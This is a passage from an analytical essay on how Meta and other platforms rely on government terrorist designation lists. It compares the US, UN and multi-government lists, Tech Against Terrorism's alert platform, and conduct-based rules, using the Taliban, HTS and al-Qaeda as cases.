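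A company that defers to governments still has to choose which ones. Faiza Patel and Mary Pat Dwyer of the Brennan Center illustrated this in Just Security with Israel's October 2021 decision to list six Palestinian human rights groups as terrorist organisations. They asked whether Facebook considered itself bound by that decision too. They argued that Facebook could deal with the harm its list was doing only once it admitted that it chose the names itself.

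Iran responded to the American listing of the IRGC by listing the US military and the Pentagon in 2020, according to *Risk Mitigation in Applying Government Terrorist Designation Lists*, advice to companies from GIFCT, the industry's counterterrorism forum. A company that followed both governments' lists would have to ban praise of both the IRGC and the US military. Meta's policy names only American lists, so Meta may remove a tribute to an IRGC soldier but leave up the same tribute to an American one. Meta could defend this difference, perhaps by arguing that American listings have to meet criteria set by statute and face some review in court, but to do so it has to make its own judgement about the two governments.

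A supporter of deference can reply that choosing a list once, in advance, is much less dangerous than choosing names one at a time, because the company can no longer reward friends or punish critics. This is a good reply, but it holds only for a company that gives up its discretion. Meta adds names of its own, keeps some that the United States has removed, and wrote a private exception for Syria's president. Its users are therefore subject to the political bias of the American lists and still have little protection from Meta's own bias.

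### The case against copying a list

States often list their enemies as terrorists. Bashar al-Assad's government called protesters terrorists in 2011, and China has listed the World Uighur Congress, an organisation of exiles critical of the Communist Party, alongside Uighur groups that have carried out attacks. Democracies have more safeguards, but Meserole and Byman found signs that politics influenced their lists too. They compared the lists of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence and define terrorism in similar ways. If those governments listed every group that fitted their definitions, the five lists should have been similar. But nearly half of the groups were on only one list, and 11 were on all five. That count includes names on the UN list as part of New Zealand's, and without them it falls to five.

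Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad and the PKK were on all five lists, but the Philippine group Abu Sayyaf was not. Meserole and Byman accept that all of these groups belong on a terrorist list, but suspect that Israel and Turkey were better at persuading their allies. They point out that the United States renewed the PKK's listing in 2019 while negotiating with Turkey over missiles. This is weak evidence, since the group had been on the list for more than 20 years. Together, the five lists included only three far-right groups, two of which Canada had added that June.

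Some of this variation probably just reflects which groups threaten each country. Britain lists groups from Northern Ireland because they threaten Britain, and New Zealand has no particular reason to. A sensible national list can leave out most of the world's terrorists, which is a reason for a global platform not to treat it as a neutral account of who is a terrorist.

Governments also change their lists as their foreign policy changes, so a platform's restrictions on a group can appear or vanish even though the group has done nothing new. Restrictions can also outlast a listing. Patel and Dwyer noticed that the Facebook list leaked in October 2021 still included the Houthis and their affiliates, eight months after the Biden administration removed the movement from the FTO list. According to the Reiss Center on Law and Security's *State Dept’s Foreign Terrorist Designations Undermine Claims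 of “Antifa” Threat* (2025), the terrorism analyst Tom Joscelyn fears that the US government could use its newer, loosely defined listings of alleged Antifa groups against Americans' civil liberties.

When many companies copy a government's list, they also copy its mistakes. If Meta wrongly bans a group on its own judgement, the group's supporters can still argue their case on YouTube or X, but they may have no large platform left if the State Department wrongly lists the group and every platform defers. Tools that platforms share can spread a decision further. After Canada listed James Mason, an American neo-Nazi writer, Tech Against Terrorism began to alert companies around the world to his material. GIFCT (2022) agreed to share hashes of links that Tech Against Terrorism had flagged, provided they also met GIFCT's own criteria. Few people will object in Mason's case, and each company is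 still supposed to check before it removes anything. But Fishman points out that some platforms have only a few employees, and they are unlikely to reopen a question that a government seems to have settled.

The people with most at stake also lose some of their means of disputing the label. Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, quoted by Patel and Dwyer, said that people in places where listed groups help to govern "need to be able to discuss those groups with nuance". In late 2024, a Syrian might have wanted to argue that HTS had changed and no longer belonged on a terrorist list. The obvious evidence was what the group's leader was now promising, but posting one of his statements without an explanatory caption counted as channelling. An opponent could quote the same statement to condemn it. Meta's rules don't forbid anyone to say that a listing is wrong, and a careful writer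 could make the case in neutral language. But the rules make it riskier to argue against a listing than for it, including in the society that knows the group best.

### Would companies judge any better?

Platforms would not necessarily judge more fairly than governments. Facebook apparently chose by itself to list the Oromo Liberation Army while leaving out other forces in Ethiopia with worse records. Companies also have commercial reasons to please the governments of large markets, and their staff share the assumptions of the places where they live. Patel and Dwyer cite leaked guidance that let moderators allow some calls for violence, and a Facebook spokesperson gave "We should kill Osama bin Laden" as an example of a permitted one. Most Americans would agree with that exception, but it still means that a company is deciding whose killing people may call for.

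One clear advantage of independent judgement is that platforms can act against dangerous groups no government has listed. Fishman warns that if the law pushed companies to concentrate on legally banned groups, they might neglect the Ku Klux Klan and The Base, a violent neo-Nazi network. They would also probably remove too many posts by people who share a cause or a culture with a banned group, such as supporters of Palestinian or Kashmiri independence and fans of *narcocorridos*, Mexican ballads about drug traffickers. Fishman helped to build Facebook's system and has some interest in defending its freedom. His argument was against legal compulsion, but a company that chose to rely on government lists alone would face the same incentives.

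Companies can therefore make mistakes whether they make their own designations or follow a government's, but their own mistakes are easier to correct. Meta could reverse a bad designation of its own immediately, and the Oversight Board could press it to do so. If a US listing is mistaken, Meta's rules require it to wait for the US government to correct it.

### Accounts and other people's speech

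All these arguments apply differently to posts that praise a group than to accounts. Intelligence helps in deciding who may hold an account, because a government may know that a charity's page belongs to an armed group's fundraisers. It is of little use for judging a stranger's post, since a government can't learn from intercepted messages whether the woman who thanks the Northern Front's clinic is making violence more likely.

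The argument from accountability is weakened most, because a US listing restricts money, supplies and travel, but not independent praise. A platform that bans praise because of a listing adds a speech rule that no legislature voted for to a decision about money and membership. It is therefore not deferring to any government's judgement about praise. In Britain, Parliament has criminalised some supportive statements about banned groups, so a platform that removes those statements for British users is deferring to Parliament's judgement.

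Fishman's 2019 essay sorts what terrorists do online by function, which helps show how much each kind of restriction hinders an armed group. Terrorists store videos, build an audience, prove that statements are authentic (which Fishman calls "brand control"), keep supporters together, raise money, communicate secretly and gather information. An official account on a large platform can serve most of these purposes at once. A stranger who reposts a speech gives the group some extra audience but cannot prove that the speech is authentic. A stranger's praise for a clinic serves almost none of these purposes, although regular tributes might help keep supporters together.

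Mistakes about accounts are also easier to contain than mistakes about praise. A wrongly banned group knows it has lost its page and can complain or publish elsewhere, as Hamas and Hezbollah have long done on their own websites. But a wrong rule about praise affects everyone who might want to mention the group, and most of them will never find out which name the platform objected to.

The exception is a listed group that governs. When Afghans cannot find a public office online because the Taliban run it, even the ban on accounts mainly harms the public. A company may still decide to keep the Taliban off because hosting a listed group carries real legal risk, but it should recognise that harm.

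### A working model of limited deference

Tech Against Terrorism has put its views into practice in its Terrorist Content Analytics Platform, whose scope roughly matches what these arguments support. The platform, launched in November 2020 with Canadian government money, searches for terrorist material and alerts companies to it. Tech Against Terrorism's *Transparency Report* explains that the platform includes only official material from groups that selected democracies or international bodies have listed, so it does not cover praise from ordinary users.

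Analysts find and verify an item, and the software emails the company a link, the name of the group and, if the content is graphic, a warning. The company decides what to do. In the year to November 2022, the platform sent 10,174 alerts to 57 companies, and 82% of the material came down. Companies removed 84% of the content the platform reported from Islamist groups and 61% of what it reported from the far right. The gap was wider in the first year, at 94% and 50%.

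Tech Against Terrorism attributes the gap partly to the small number of governments that list far-right groups, and says companies are more confident when several governments agree. That fits the figures, but the type of website also matters. Video hosts removed everything the platform reported, while archiving sites removed less than half, so part of the gap could come from where each movement stores its files.

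Even this model involves a good deal of choice. The US had sanctioned the Taliban for many years, but the platform added the movement only on August 23, 2021, eight days after the Taliban took Kabul. A post quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation said that "recent events in Afghanistan" had sped up the decision. The platform added Hamas and Hezbollah in 2024, although the United States had listed both since 1997. Tech Against Terrorism explained that it was responding to the threat as well as to international listings. So a government listing makes a group eligible, and the staff decide when to act on it. That seems sensible for a small organisation, but it is not the pure deference to governments that its 2023 report recommends.

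When it does act, it can also act very broadly. When Canada listed the Houthis in December 2024, Tech Against Terrorism (2024) called on social media companies to remove all accounts, networks and content affiliated with the movement, which governed Yemen's capital at the time, and on web hosts to stop serving it. Because the system identifies official material wherever it appears, it can flag a commander's speech as readily when a journalist posts it as when a recruiter does, and the company that receives the alert has to tell the two apart.

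The most original part of Tech Against Terrorism's policy relies on rulings about individual publications rather than lists of groups. New Zealand's Classification Office, a public body, can ban a publication, and people can appeal against the ban. Tech Against Terrorism uses these rulings to report the manifestos and livestreams of attackers who belonged to no organisation, such as the man who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011. Officials can read a single document and give reasons for their decision, which nobody can do for everything that might be said about Hezbollah. But an office that reads documents one by one could not keep up with the amount of content Meta removes in an hour.

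### Five alternatives and three groups

A platform that didn't want to copy the US lists could use the UN's list, accept only names that several governments share, apply its own definition, or judge conduct without any list. It could also press governments for a fairer list. The table shows how these options, Meta's present rule and Tech Against Terrorism's model would apply to al-Qaeda, the Taliban and HTS as they stood in early December 2024. Al-Qaeda is the easy case. The Taliban had governed Afghanistan for more than three years, and HTS was about to take Damascus.

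| Option | Al-Qaeda | The Taliban | HTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's rule: everyone on the US lists | Restricted | Restricted, as an SDGT | Restricted |
| UN list for Islamic State and al-Qaeda | Restricted | Not restricted; the UN keeps a separate sanctions list for the Taliban | Restricted |
| Names that several governments share | Restricted | Depends how many must agree; the United States and Canada both list it | Restricted; the United States and Britain both listed it, as did the UN |
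| Meta's own definition, without the US lists | Restricted | Probably not, because it runs a state | Probably restricted until it took power |
| Rules on conduct, with no list | Only harmful posts come down | Only harmful posts come down | Only harmful posts come down, probably including both Syrian speeches |
| Government list with reasons, appeals and expiry | Restricted | Depends on the latest review | Probably still restricted |
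| Tech Against Terrorism's model | Official material reported | Official material reported | Not among the groups it named in 2022 |

**The UN list** has the broadest agreement behind it, and a United Nations monitoring report (2025) confirms that both al-Qaeda and HTS were on it when the rebels took the capital. But it leaves out a lot. GIFCT (2021) acknowledged that when its shared database was tied to UN sanctions, the manifestos of the Christchurch attacker and of the gunman at a Walmart in El Paso did not qualify. A company could instead use the UN's consolidated list, which covers all UN sanctions and so includes the Taliban, but Meserole and Byman note that many names on that list have never been connected to terrorism. Because UN listing decisions require consensus, one power can't add a name alone, but it can delay a removal that everyone else supports.

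**Requiring several governments to agree** would filter out eccentric or vindictive listings, such as Iran's listing of the Pentagon. GIFCT advises companies to compare national lists with those of international bodies, and to prefer governments that publish their criteria. But allies share intelligence and do one another favours, so five governments may agree without having judged the group independently. The PKK would still be listed, while most far-right groups would not. The company would also have to decide which governments count and how many must agree, and that decision would determine whether the Taliban is listed.

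A company's own definition would apply the same test to a militia in Idaho and one in Idlib. Meserole and Byman suggest a slight revision of Facebook's definition that still leaves out governments. Finding out which groups fit the definition is harder than wording it. They estimate that a team able to keep a global list current would cost up to several million dollars a year, which Meta can afford but a start-up cannot. Leaving out governments also means, oddly, that the Taliban would come off the list by winning the war. And the definition doesn't specify how far back to look, so two honest analysts could disagree about a group like HTS, which had left al-Qaeda years before.

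In *How to create a terrorism designation process useful to technology companies*, Byman proposes that companies, governments, academics and civil society share the cost of building one database of possible terrorist groups and updating it as attacks happen. Each company could then apply its own criteria to the same facts. This would separate the record of what a group did from the decision about what to call it, and people could check both. Somebody would have to keep funding the database indefinitely, though, and the best-known academic database of terrorist attacks had just lost its main source of government funding when Meserole and Byman wrote.

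**Rules on conduct** would ban threats, recruitment, fundraising for violence and celebration of killing, whoever the speaker or subject was. This is the most attractive option for ordinary users, who would not need to know who was on a list. But it would give armed groups too much freedom. Al-Qaeda could open an official page, post only sermons and condolences, and send its audience elsewhere for the banned material. Moderators would also have trouble recognising a fundraiser for weapons without knowing which names belong to armed groups, so platforms would probably end up keeping some kind of list for internal use.

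In the Syrian case, the Oversight Board found that both speeches broke Meta's separate ban on inciting violence, so Meta might well have removed them even without a terrorist list. But without a list, Meta would also have had no exception allowing threats against listed groups, so it would have removed calls to shoot the rebels on the same terms as the rebels' calls to shoot Assad's soldiers. That rule would have been fairer to the two sides, but no more helpful to civilians trying to follow the war unless Meta also made allowance for news.

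**A reformed government list** would answer many of the objections to secrecy. Tech Against Terrorism wants governments to publish their procedures, let judges inspect the evidence, review each listing regularly and involve human rights lawyers. The UN's special rapporteur on counterterrorism has made similar demands of regional bodies, according to GCHRAGD's *SR on Counter Terrorism and Human Rights* (2025), which stresses precise definitions and strict due process because governments can use sanctions against journalists and activists. Tech Against Terrorism's survey found that Australia reviews its listings every three years but offers no appeal, while Britain allows appeals but has no regular review. An expiry date would be a stronger safeguard than either, because listings would lapse unless the government renewed them.

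No platform can create such a list, however, and even a well-run one would change slowly. HTS overthrew Assad in 12 days. On December 15, 2024, the UN's envoy for Syria called for a quick end to sanctions. Two days later, Levitt (2024) argued in *How Hayat Tahrir al-Sham Landed on U.S. Terrorist Lists* that the group should stay on the American lists for now. Both positions were reasonable a week after the government fell, and no appeal procedure would have settled the matter by December 7, when Meta removed the photograph of al-Sharaa.

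Every government list in the table would still have included HTS that day, so a better list would not have helped the two Syrian users. A different rule about how a listing affects other people's posts might have helped them, and a platform can make that change on its own. It could close the accounts of groups that several governments list, and judge other users only by their conduct. This would protect both the woman who thanked the clinic and the resident of Shaheed Karim Road.

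Reposts of a group's own statements would still be hard to judge. Tech Against Terrorism's approach also catches journalists who repost them, while a rule based only on conduct allows unlimited reposts of al-Qaeda's milder preaching. Platforms could separate these reposts by asking whether civilians live under the group's control or in the path of its army, since those civilians may need to know what it says. An Afghan who reposts a Taliban decree is telling neighbours what the law is, but al-Qaeda's central leadership governs nobody, and few people need its sermons to stay safe.
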